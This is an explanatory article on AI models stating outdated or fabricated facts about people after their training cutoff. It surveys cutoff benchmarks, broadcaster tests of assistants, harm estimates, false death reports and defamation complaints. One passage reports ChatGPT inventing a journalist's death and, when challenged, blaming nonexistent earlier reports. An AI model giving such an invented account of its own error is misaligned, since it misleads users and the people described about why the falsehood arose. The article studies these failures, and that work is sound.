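# Outdated facts about living people in AI models after the training cutoff

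## What a training cutoff is and what changes about people after it

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, called its training cutoff. Afterwards people leave office, die, change their names or win appeals against old convictions, and the model may go on stating what was true before. On May 6, 2025, the German parliament elected Friedrich Merz chancellor in place of Olaf Scholz. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that Google sells to software developers, learned from text that ends in January 2025. If someone asks it who the German chancellor is with web search switched off, its training supports the answer Scholz. In September 2026, sixteen months after Merz took office, Google was still serving the Gemini 2.5 models to existing customers and promised to continue "until further notice".

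### Where a model's facts come from

A language model is trained to predict the next word in a text. It computes a probability for every word that might come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model completes "the German chancellor, Olaf" with "Scholz", because sentences in the training text continued that way. A model's stored knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without search or help from the user. The weights contain no entry for Germany that an engineer could look up and overwrite.

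A second phase of training, on sample conversations and people's ratings of answers, turns the predictor into an assistant and may add some later facts. Then the company stops changing the weights and releases the model. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing.

Continually training a finished model on the news can be impractical if the model is large, and it can damage what the model learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025, *LLMLagBench*). So major updates are rare, and companies mostly release new models instead.

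A model's weights do not contain today's date. The model can get it from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company running the model places before every conversation. If the date is missing there and no search supplies it, the model may have no way to tell from the conversation how long ago its training text ended.

### The cutoffs of current models

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a training cutoff of June 2026 for the company's four current Claude models (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists April 30, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card (2026) lists March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge stops at January 2025 in some domains, which it does not name. A user therefore cannot tell whether the model's information about a given person is eight months old or almost two years old.

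In early December 2026, even the newest of these models are at least five months behind, and they will be much further behind before they are retired. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, has a cutoff of January 2026. Anthropic commits on its *Claude Fable 5* page not to retire the model before June 9, 2027, when its stored knowledge will be more than sixteen months old. The *GPT-6 Astra* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives September 8, 2027 as the earliest end date for that model, about sixteen months after its cutoff. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had a cutoff of June 2024, on June 1, 2026.

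Firms that have built and tested software around one model want it to stay available and its behavior to stay the same, so OpenAI lets customers lock in a particular version. Models with openly published weights can stay in use even longer, since anyone who has downloaded a copy can run it indefinitely.

Cutoffs also differ between models from the same company. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* listed dates from August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 to January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Someone who switches from one Claude model to another may therefore get facts that are more than two years older or newer.

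### Why knowledge runs out before the stated date

A model's effective cutoff on a subject is the date up to which its answers on that subject are current. It is often earlier than the stated cutoff, mainly because people go on writing about an event for years. Suppose a company had stopped collecting text on June 6, 2025, a month after Merz's election as German chancellor. The text would have included one month of writing with Merz as chancellor and forty-one months with Scholz. The biographies, lecture notes and passing mentions in unrelated articles would not have been written yet. A month of headlines is probably enough for a model to learn of a new head of government, but a single press release may well not be enough for it to learn of a new hospital director. When the training text contains both the old fact and the new one, the old one usually appears in far more sentences.

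*Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an account by the research institute Ai2 of work by Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues, describes two technical causes that add to this. A web crawl made this month still picks up pages that nobody has updated for years. Companies also delete near-duplicate texts before training, and the version of a page they keep may be an old one.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues found this by collecting dated versions of the same documents and measuring each version's perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model. For a text of N words to which the model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), so a familiar text scores low. If perplexity starts to rise with the versions from a certain month, the model's information on that subject stops at about that month. In many cases it stopped well before the claimed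 cutoff. The researchers could see why by inspecting Olmo's training data, but they could only infer the reason for closed models.

Anthropic acknowledges the problem by distinguishing a model's training data cutoff from its "reliable knowledge cutoff", which it defines as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. But its *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 for both. Since the last months before any cutoff have the least text, there is some reason to doubt that the model's knowledge is reliable through that date.

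### Finding the boundary from outside

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies seldom give. LLMLagBench, which Pęzik and colleagues built at the University of Lodz, needs only the model's answers. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and selected by hand the 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the news broke. For example, a question about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death qualified, but one about the date of Cinco de Mayo did not. The final set has about seven questions for each week of the period.

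Each tested model answers all the questions, with instructions not to speculate and to write "I don't know" where necessary. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. On 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.81 and 0.83). An algorithm then looks for breaks in the scores, arranged by date. It divides the series into segments so that scores stay close to their segment's average, and it adds a penalty for each cut so that it cuts only where the average really shifts. The number of breaks does not have to be set in advance.

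| Model | Company's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Breaks in its scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |

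The scores of xAI's Grok-4 match its stated cutoff, averaging about 1.7 out of 2 until late 2024 and then dropping. The score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B drops ten months before its stated cutoff, and the last drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the opening example, comes seven months early. Asking a model for its cutoff can't replace testing, since all five models gave dates earlier than their makers did, in one case by almost three years.

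Claude Sonnet 4 is unusual. Its average is 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards, while the share of questions it declines rises from 29% to 47% to 95%. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main training data may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a thinner selection of later text. Their own results make this doubtful, because at least eleven of the models they tested, from nine companies, have their first break in the same two weeks of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training at the same time. The questions may get harder from that point, or less news text may have been open to everyone's crawlers. Sonnet 4's knowledge of 2023 and 2024 really is patchy if there was less text, but if the questions got harder, the February break does not mark a boundary in its knowledge. The same doubt does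 not apply to the December 2024 break, which falls within weeks of Anthropic's stated date.

Models differ as much in how they respond to questions beyond their boundary as in where that boundary falls. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions after its last break. GPT-OSS-120B declined 32% and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, only 13%; both attempted most of the rest and got most of them wrong. Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model with a high refusal rate may decline because its maker trained it to decline questions about events after a certain date, even though its weights contain some information about them.

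LLMLagBench locates the point in time where a model's knowledge ends, not how often the model states outdated facts. Its questions can make such errors less likely by revealing what has changed. "On what date did George Foreman die?" reveals that Foreman, the boxer, is dead, while a user who asks what Foreman is doing these days gives no such hint. Grading can also miss errors. Foreman died on March 21, 2025, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that the grader might give full marks to the reply that he "is still alive as of 2025", because it sounds reasonable. Such errors are rare enough not to move the breaks, but this one would matter to a relative of Foreman reading the answer.

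### Four kinds of change

The most visible changes are in people's roles, as when Friedrich Merz replaced Olaf Scholz as German chancellor. Many of these changes come on a schedule, after an election or at the end of a term, so a model could in principle work out that one was due.

The date of a death usually can't be known in advance, and one death can make several stored facts false. When a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in New York on December 4, 2024, any model with an earlier cutoff became out of date about both whether Thompson was alive and who ran the company.

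People change their names through marriage, divorce, gender transition or personal choice. A Los Angeles court approved Kanye West's change of name to Ye in October 2021, weeks after OpenAI's stated September 2021 training cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The name a transgender person had before transition is usually called a "deadname".

Legal status changes when a court overturns a conviction, a head of state grants a pardon or a prosecutor drops a charge. On May 24, 2024, a British act of Parliament quashed the convictions of hundreds of people who had run local post offices. Courts had found them guilty of theft or fraud based on evidence from faulty accounting software. Most of them were never famous, so a model's information about one of them may consist of a single local report of the trial.

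All four can become outdated because they are in the present tense. "Scholz was chancellor in 2024" and "a court convicted her in 2006" will never go out of date, though after 2024 the second leaves out the most important fact about the case.

### Outdated, fabricated, or about someone else

An outdated fact is a statement that used to be true but is now false. It differs from a fabricated fact, which was never true, such as a plausible date of death that a model invents for someone who is alive. A model can also attach a true fact to the wrong person with the same name, as when it credits Michael Jordan, the Berkeley computer scientist, with the basketball player's six championships.

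Invented details, outdated facts and mistaken identities may look alike to the person concerned, but they call for different checks. Invented details tend to vary when someone asks the same question several times, so repetition can expose them. An outdated fact tends to come back identical each time because the training text consistently supports it. Older newspapers will confirm it too, so only a newer document shows the error. With a mistaken identity, even a newer document may not help if it is also about the other Michael Jordan, but a detail that separates the two, such as an employer or a town, does.

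Developers and researchers have four main remedies for outdated facts. With search, also called retrieval, the model fetches documents, for instance from the web, and answers from them. A hedge tells the reader how old or uncertain the information in an answer is. Knowledge editing changes a few of the model's weights so that it states the new fact instead of the old one. Unlearning trains the model to stop stating certain information, which removes the old fact without supplying the new one.

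## Measuring how often models give outdated facts about people

Nobody seems to have published the share of AI answers about people that state an outdated fact. Two kinds of test come close, but neither covers everything a developer would need. Journalists have graded news answers from assistants with web search, and researchers have asked models without search who holds a given office and compared the answers with a database.

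### The broadcasters' study of 2025

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest tests with human judges. The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it in 18 countries and 14 languages with the BBC and 21 other broadcasting organizations. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, they put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which can search the web. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?". Testers asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test.

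The 271 journalists who judged the answers did not know which assistant had written which. They rated 2,709 answers to the common questions and 353 answers to local questions that some broadcasters had added. They marked each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day it was given, so later developments did not count against it.

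They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. This figure includes answers with correct facts but no link to a source, so it is not a rate of factual error. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%. Significant accuracy issues appeared in 20% of the answers, with all four assistants between 18% and 22%. The 20% includes misquotations. Without them, the result tables add up to 464 answers, or 17%.

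EBU calls outdated information "one of the most common issues" but gives no separate rate for it, so it is unknown how many of these errors were outdated facts. The journalists rated accuracy as a whole and described each mistake in a free-text field. EBU also counts "hallucinated and/or outdated information" together on its summary page.

On May 28, 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told testers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was the current head of the Catholic Church. Within two days, Gemini and Copilot made the same mistake in answers to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. In answers to the German broadcaster DW, ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as secretary general of NATO, though Mark Rutte had replaced Stoltenberg the previous October. Gemini named Paul Van Tigchelt as Belgium's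 justice minister after he had left the post.

As a rough lower limit, 3% of the answers to the question about the pope were wrong. Yle ran the test in both Finnish and Swedish, which brings the total to 23 rounds with four assistants each, so the journalists saw at most 92 answers to the question. EBU reported three wrong ones, but the true share could be much higher because EBU only picked out examples.

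An earlier BBC study found both outdated and fabricated facts. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* reports that ChatGPT described a Hamas leader as active months after his death, and that Perplexity made up details about the death of the science journalist Michael Mosley.

The EBU and its members wanted to repeat the research "on a rolling basis", according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* page. As of early December 2026, no second international round seems to have appeared, and the companies have since replaced most of the models behind these assistants.

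### Tests of newer assistants

The closest thing to an update is *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*, from Search Engine World, a trade blog for search marketers. It tested 15 assistants in early July 2026 on 50 questions in German and English. The answers to 44 of the questions had recently changed, and 12 of those questions were about people and offices. The other six were controls whose answers had stayed the same.

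In the test, 242 of 1,500 answers (16%) were outdated or wrong. The 1,500 include 180 answers to control questions, none of which the assistants got wrong. For the changed facts alone, the rate was 242 of 1,320, or 18%. Some of the 242 answers were wrong but not outdated. For example, Perplexity gave a German tax allowance that matched neither the current year's figure nor the previous year's. There is no separate figure for facts about people.

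Out of 100 answers each, Claude gave no outdated or wrong ones, ChatGPT gave 8, Gemini 16 and Copilot 52. The author thinks the assistants that searched on every question stayed current, but Copilot visibly searched too and still came last. The counts come from one person reading answers off screens, and the author calls them "directional, not lab-grade". They are still good evidence that the problem persisted in mid-2026, and that an average over all assistants would be of little use to someone who uses only one.

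For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored them on timeliness, among other things. Its fact checkers also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current. The 22 questions they graded by hand cover simple facts and civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support, so they provide little evidence about individual people.

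### Benchmarks built on office holders

Tests of stored knowledge need dated facts, and Wikidata, the public database connected with Wikipedia, has start and end dates for the holders of many offices. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) used it to test 18 models on 130 facts: the heads of state and government of 47 countries, the teams of 28 athletes, and the heads of 23 companies and international organizations. Their program fetched the correct answers from Wikidata during the test, on December 18, 2023. An answer counted as outdated if it matched an earlier entry for the same office.

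| Model | Outdated, heads of state and government | Outdated, athletes' teams | Outdated, heads of organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12% | 25% | 4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 43% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 42% | 36% | 21% |
| GPT-J | 47% | 50% | 37% |

These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but two decisions in the method still matter for anyone building on it. Mousavi and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and counted the model as current if even one answer was. This overstates how current an inconsistent model is, and Llama 2's base version gave inconsistent answers to 76% of the questions. They also told most of the models in the table to answer with the name only, because ChatGPT otherwise replied that its information ended in January 2022 and recommended a news source. Removing these caveats lets the benchmark measure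 what a model has stored, but it exaggerates how often an ordinary user would have received an outdated name without a caveat.

Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, also collected handovers of office from Wikidata, and they checked them more strictly. The new holder's term had to begin where the old one ended, and the old holder had to have served long enough to leave a mark on the training text. Instead of reading the model's answers, they compared how probable each name was as an answer. For a name a of n tokens (the word pieces a model works with) and a question q, the score is

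s(a, q) = (1/n) Σ ln P(tokenᵢ)

Dividing by n keeps long names from scoring lower just because they are long. The model prefers the outdated answer when s(old, q) is greater than s(new, q).

In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) looked only at handovers where they could show that the model had learned the new name. Across four models with open weights, the old holder still scored higher than the new one in 4.1% to 10.3% of these handovers. Putting a date before the question reversed the preference in 61% to 81% of the cases where the old holder had scored higher. So a model can prefer an outdated name even when the change is in its training data, and a test that covers only changes after the cutoff will miss these errors. The four were base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant, so the percentages do not carry over to products.

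No benchmark seems to have tested the commercial models in use in late 2026 on who holds which office. The best evidence on current models' stored knowledge comes from a test about places.

### When the answer key is out of date

Many benchmarks have a fixed answer key, which goes out of date just as a model's knowledge does. If a quiz written in 2023 gave Scholz as the correct answer to "Who is the German chancellor?", then in June 2025 a model that had learned nothing since 2023 would have scored higher on that question than one that correctly answered Merz.

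Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, tried to measure this in five popular question sets published between 2017 and 2023. They picked out the questions whose answers can change and looked up the current answers by web search in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the keys no longer matched. Then they computed what they call the evaluation misleading rate. With ŷ for the model's answer, y for the key and y* for the current answer, and N questions, it is

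EMR = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ* and ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ]

A model's answer counts as 1 if it is current but the answer key marks it wrong, and 0 otherwise. Across eight models, the rate of such answers ranged from 8% to 24%, and it was above 10% in most combinations of model and question set.

I would not lean on the exact figures.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 24% on a set of questions in which 24% of the answer keys were out of date. This would mean the model gave the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated key. But GPT-4o mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, so its score may partly reflect agreement with its own output. Outdated keys do distort scores, whatever the size of the effect, and the distortion is worst for people who change jobs most often.

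Fetching the answer key at the time of the test, as the Trento researchers did, avoids the problem as long as the database is up to date. They had to drop three of their 50 countries because their Wikidata entries were incomplete.

### Unchanged facts as controls

On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and replaced about 10,000 wards, the smallest administrative units, with 3,321. Phan and Nguyen built a test of 7,995 questions about this reform. Each question comes with the answer after the reform and, if the reform changed the answer, usually the old one too. The old answer lets a program distinguish an outdated reply from one that was never true.

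The reform left some provinces and wards unchanged. Phan and Nguyen sorted their ward questions into four groups, according to whether the province had changed and whether the ward had. The group where neither had changed serves as a control, because outdated knowledge can explain almost none of the mistakes in it. Seven small models that had not learned of the reform got 73% to 91% of the control questions right. Where both had changed, they got at most 1% right and gave the old answer in 88% to 95% of cases. This suggests that the models did not fail simply because they know little about Vietnam. But Phan and Nguyen caution that the control questions name the unit they ask about, so a model can get them right by repeating the name.

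Controls also expose the opposite mistake, where a model reports a change that never happened. When Phan and Nguyen added "as of" and a recent date to their questions, two Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, began placing unchanged wards in neighboring provinces, and their accuracy on those wards fell by 18 to 21 points. A model that reacted this way to questions about people might report that a minister who is still in office has resigned.

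Of the 67 tested models, 20 had learned of the reform. When asked about an old address with no date in the question, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised that to as much as 100%. Putting today's date in the system prompt had much less effect. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. A closed test with no dates in its questions would therefore wrongly count most of these models as not having learned of the reform.

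Models may respond differently to questions about office holders, because "Who is the Pope?" can only be about the current pope, while a question that names an abolished district can reasonably be read as being about the old map.

### Building a test

A developer can combine these methods into a test of outdated facts about people:

1. Collect dated histories. For each person, record every value of the fact with its start date, end date and source, and check a sample against a second source that does not copy the first.
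2. Select facts that changed after the model's effective cutoff, and keep the old value. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, labeled 3,511 Wikidata queries in this way, separately for each model's cutoff. Add some changes from the last year before the cutoff, where a model may know both values and prefer the old one.
3. Match each changed fact with one of the same kind that could have changed and did not. For a model with a cutoff of January 2025 and a test in June 2025, the German chancellor would be a changed fact and the German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, its control.
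4. Write the questions in the present tense, in several wordings, without revealing the change. Do not ask for the name only, since that removes the hedges.
5. Run every question with search off and with search on, and record whether the model really searched. Note whether the system prompt contains today's date.
6. Label each answer by hand, or check a program's labels against those of two people.

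An evaluation needs more labels than right and wrong. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, a 2026 paper, sorts answers about recurring events into current, behind, hallucinated and refused.

 That paper's four classes have no room for hedges, which matter a great deal to a reader. For the question "Who is the German chancellor?", asked in June 2025, a fuller set would be:

| Answer | Label |
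|---|---|
| Friedrich Merz | current |
| Olaf Scholz | outdated, no hedge |
| Olaf Scholz as of January 2025, though there has been an election since | outdated, hedged |
| Olaf Scholz, whom Friedrich Merz replaced in May 2025 | both, old name first |
| Armin Laschet, who lost the 2021 election | fabricated |
| I don't know who holds the office now | declined |

The fourth label is needed because Claude models often answered the Vietnamese questions in that form. Someone who reads such an answer to the end gets the right fact, but a program that extracts the first name mentioned gets the wrong one.

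The number of different facts matters more than the number of answers. The Search Engine World test had 195 control answers without an error, but they covered only six facts, and if one assistant gets a fact right, the others mostly will too. Phan and Nguyen account for this by using the 24 provinces behind 80 answers as the sample size, so finding no errors in those answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%. The same calculation for six facts gives up to 46%. A few hundred different people would be a reasonable minimum for a test that compares offices, deaths and other changes.

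Repeated runs also matter because the label for a question can change from one run to the next. When Phan and Nguyen asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same 80 questions three times, its answers got the same label every time on only 56% of the questions.

### An illustrative estimate

The rate that a company would want to know is the share of all answers about people that are outdated and carry no hedge. One can write it as a product of four shares, each taken among the cases that the previous one leaves. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic:

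- 10% of questions about people concern facts that can change;
- 20% of those facts have changed since the model's cutoff;
- the model answers 30% of those questions without searching;
- it gives the old fact without a hedge in 60% of those answers.

The product is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.36%, or about one answer in 280.

The average does not show how the errors are distributed. For questions about a fact that has changed, the error rate is 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%, so the person concerned would encounter the error almost one time in five. The July 2026 test found the same rate for changed facts, but the match is a coincidence because the inputs here are made up.

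The formula also leaves out searches that fail to find the current fact. In the broadcasters' study, all four assistants could search, but some still named Francis as pope. If one in ten answers that used search gave the old fact, that would add 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.14%, for a total of 0.50%.

Nobody outside the companies seems to have measured the first share, because it requires a representative sample of what users ask. The second can be estimated for public offices from Wikidata's dates, which show how often the officeholder changes. The true share would be higher if, as is probable, users ask more about people who have just been in the news. Companies can measure the third from their own logs, but none appears to have published it.

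The fourth share has been measured only partially, and the results vary widely. In the Lodz researchers' test, models declined between 13% and 99% of the questions after the boundary. In the Vietnamese test, the 14 models that rarely gave the new province gave the old one alone in 14% to 100% of their answers. Depending on the model, the fourth share could therefore be close to zero or close to one, and the estimate that includes it could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.6%.

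Measuring a final rate of 0.36% directly, to within a tenth of a percentage point, would require checking about 14,000 answers, nearly all of them correct. It takes less work to get the first and third shares from logs and measure the fourth on a few hundred facts known to have changed.

### People the tests leave out

Mousavi and colleagues deliberately chose subjects likely to appear often in most models' training data: the largest economies, the top athletes and the biggest companies. Hossain and colleagues used five kinds of public position. The 30 common questions in the broadcasters' study were about world news. None of these tests has a category for people who have changed their names or had convictions overturned.

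The broadcasters' study includes one relevant case. The BBC added a question about Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction was quashed after he had spent more than 38 years in prison. ChatGPT reported the exoneration but wrote that the police had reopened the investigation afterwards. The BBC article it cited made clear that the new investigation had begun while the appeal was still under way. The journalist who graded the answer called it "materially unfair" to the police.

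It is hard to guess how the results would change for people who were never famous. A model may have no information about a school principal who retired last year and decline to answer, which would make outdated facts rarer. If it does have information, its training data and search results may not include a later article reporting the retirement.

Testing this is difficult for private people because it requires a dated history of their jobs, names and court cases, which nobody should compile without permission. Researchers could ask volunteers to supply their own histories and grade the models' answers about themselves, since the volunteers would immediately know which facts were outdated.

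## Judging how much harm an outdated statement does

An error rate counts every outdated answer the same, whether it names the previous chancellor or repeats a conviction that Parliament has quashed. A developer who has to decide where a model should search or hedge also needs to grade the harm. Four questions cover most of it:

1. How damaging is the statement if someone believes it? An old job title seldom hurts anyone, but a crime or an illness can.
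2. Is the person public or private? A reader can check a statement about a head of government in any newspaper. For a retired school principal, the model's answer may be all that the reader ever sees.
3. Will someone act on it? The same sentence matters more to an employer choosing between applicants than to someone settling a bet.
4. Can anyone correct it in time? Either the reader finds out before acting, or the person concerned learns of the error and complains. Complaints will usually come late, if at all, because only the user sees the answer.

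The answers do not add up like points. Serious harm takes a damaging statement, someone who acts on it and no correction beforehand, so the expected harm is closer to a product:

H = D × a × (1 − c)

Here D is the damage if someone acts on the statement, a is the probability that someone does, and c is the probability that a correction comes first. Whether the person is public has no separate term because it affects D, a and c. Strangers ask about Olaf Scholz out of curiosity, so a is small and c is close to one. Most people who look up a bookkeeper by name have some business with her and few places to check the answer, so a is larger and c is smaller. Some statements hurt a person who only reads them, such as a present-tense sentence about the reader's dead parent, and for these, reading counts as acting.

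| Outdated statement | Damage | Person | Will someone act? | Correction in time? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olaf Scholz is the German chancellor (June 2025) | almost none | public | hardly ever | yes, from any newspaper | minor |
| George Foreman is alive | distress to people who knew him | public | seldom | yes, after one search | minor, unless a relative reads it |
| Ye's legal name is Kanye West | slight | public | hardly ever | yes | minor |
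| A woman who ran a British post office has a conviction for theft, told to an employer | severe | private | yes | unlikely | severe |

Outdated statements about Scholz, Foreman and Ye do little harm because all three are famous. A chatbot that reveals a transgender woman's former name to colleagues who don't know about her transition does harm that nobody can undo. A lawyer who relies on an old list of directors may send confidential papers to someone who left the company last year. So a developer can't judge harm by the kind of change alone, for example by searching for updates on convictions but not on job titles.

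A model also rarely knows who is asking. The question "Has she ever been in trouble with the law?" could come from an employer or a curious neighbor. When the person is private and the statement is damaging, it is safer to assume the user will act on the answer.

### The two opposite errors about death

A model whose training text ends before George Foreman's death can be expected to describe him as living. The training cutoff cannot cause the opposite error, because nobody who was dead at the cutoff is alive now. A model that calls a living person dead has invented the death, confused two people with the same name or repeated a false report.

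In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot included the British broadcaster David Attenborough in lists of notable people who had died that year. Attenborough had written to a school in Leicestershire that same week, according to Windows Central's *Don't listen to Microsoft Copilot*. When someone asked the actor William Shatner if he was okay, he joked that he was not, because he had read about his own death. Copilot also misdated several earlier deaths to 2024. The question may have contributed, since it asks for a list of names and a model can fill a list with plausible ones.

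A less famous victim was the journalist Tony Polanco, who recounts the case in *WTF?! ChatGPT says that I'm dead*. In early 2023 a colleague asked ChatGPT about him and read that he had died in April 2021. Asked how he died, ChatGPT changed the date to September 13, 2021, and gave his age as 38, though he was 41 at the time. The changed date also suggests that ChatGPT invented the death. When his colleagues objected that he was alive, ChatGPT apologized and attributed the error to reports that had supposedly been circulating before its cutoff. Polanco knew of no such reports.

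Bing, which could search the web, described Polanco's life correctly but implied that he still wrote for three publications he had left. ChatGPT's error was a fabrication, but Bing's was an outdated fact, which Polanco called forgivable.

He found the whole episode amusing, and Shatner made a joke of his. Both had a large audience to tell that they were alive. For someone without one, a false death is probably much worse than a false life, and this should affect how a model handles uncertainty. Let p be the probability that a person has died since the cutoff, A the harm of calling a dead person living and B the harm of calling a living person dead. Announcing the death does less expected harm than describing the person as living only if

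p × A > (1 − p) × B, that is, p > B / (A + B)

If wrongly reporting a death does ten times as much harm as wrongly describing a dead person as alive, a ratio chosen only for illustration, then reporting a death does less expected harm only when the probability that the person has died is above about 91%. Age alone seldom makes death that likely, since even a man of 100 has a better than even chance of surviving the next year. If the only evidence is that an actor would now be 96, the model can give the date its information ends without saying whether the actor is alive.

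### What a false death record does

The worst consequences of a false report of death come when an institution believes it. The US Social Security Administration, which pays old-age and disability benefits, receives more than three million death reports a year, mainly from the states but also from relatives, funeral homes, federal agencies and financial institutions. Less than a third of one percent of these reports are wrong, according to the agency's *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025). CBS News' *What Social Security says to do if you're incorrectly listed as dead* puts the number of errors at fewer than 10,000 a year.

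The agency stops paying benefits to these people until it fixes the record, and acknowledges that the effect on them and their families can be devastating. They should go to a local office as soon as possible with an original, unexpired identity document. The agency then corrects its own record immediately. It can also give them a letter to show to employers and other organizations, which suggests that a false death record often spreads beyond the agency.

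A single mistaken report can put a living person on the Death Master File, the Social Security Administration's list of deaths. The agency's inspector general noted in 2008 that staff treated reports from funeral homes, friends and relatives as already verified and posted them to the file at once.

The agency does not list chatbots among its sources, so its figures measure the harm a false death report does, not how often AI makes this error. A chatbot could contribute to a false report only through a person, such as a bank employee who asks it about a customer and reports the answer. The employee could avoid the error by asking for a death certificate.

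### Hood, Walters and Holmen

The best-known legal cases over AI statements about people concern fabricated facts.

In 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, that ChatGPT had named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal and written that he had served time in prison, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). Hood was in fact the whistleblower, and the Supreme Court of Victoria had commended his courage, as Wilding notes in *Test case tanks*. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI but gave up the following year. The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant* reports that the case would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, more than he could afford. He would also have had to prove that ChatGPT had shown the claims to more than a few users.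 By then, Wilding writes, a newer version of ChatGPT no longer made the claims.

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun rights commentator. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights group, and ChatGPT invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled money. The court ruled on three independent grounds, described in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026). First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl knew ChatGPT's limits and had seen repeated warnings. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he could not show damages that the law would compensate, since Riehl had concluded that the accusation was false before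 acting on it.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private citizen in Norway with no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It got his hometown and the number of his sons right. The Austrian privacy organization noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on his behalf. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. The Irish regulator has since taken the lead, and the complaint was still pending in late November 2026, according to noyb.

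None of the three statements had ever been true, so the cases are only a partial guide to judging outdated facts. They show how little the law has so far offered people who could prove that a statement was false. Outdated facts are harder to catch. Riehl could see that the accusation against Walters was invented, but old newspapers would support an outdated claim about a conviction. An employer who rejects an applicant also need not give a reason, so the applicant may never learn what the chatbot wrote.

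The outdated answers described so far did little visible harm. Polanco mentions no harm from Bing's list of his old employers. The European broadcasters' journalists found assistants naming a dead pope as the current one, but they graded the answers and did not track what readers did with them. This evidence is too limited to show that outdated facts are harmless. Researchers would learn more by asking people with quashed convictions whether a chatbot's answer had ever come up when they applied for a job or looked for housing.

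### The duty to keep personal data accurate

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Under Article 5(1)(d), a company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to rectification, which lets them have false data about themselves corrected and incomplete data completed. The right to completion matters for sentences that are true but leave out what happened later, such as "a court convicted her in 2006".

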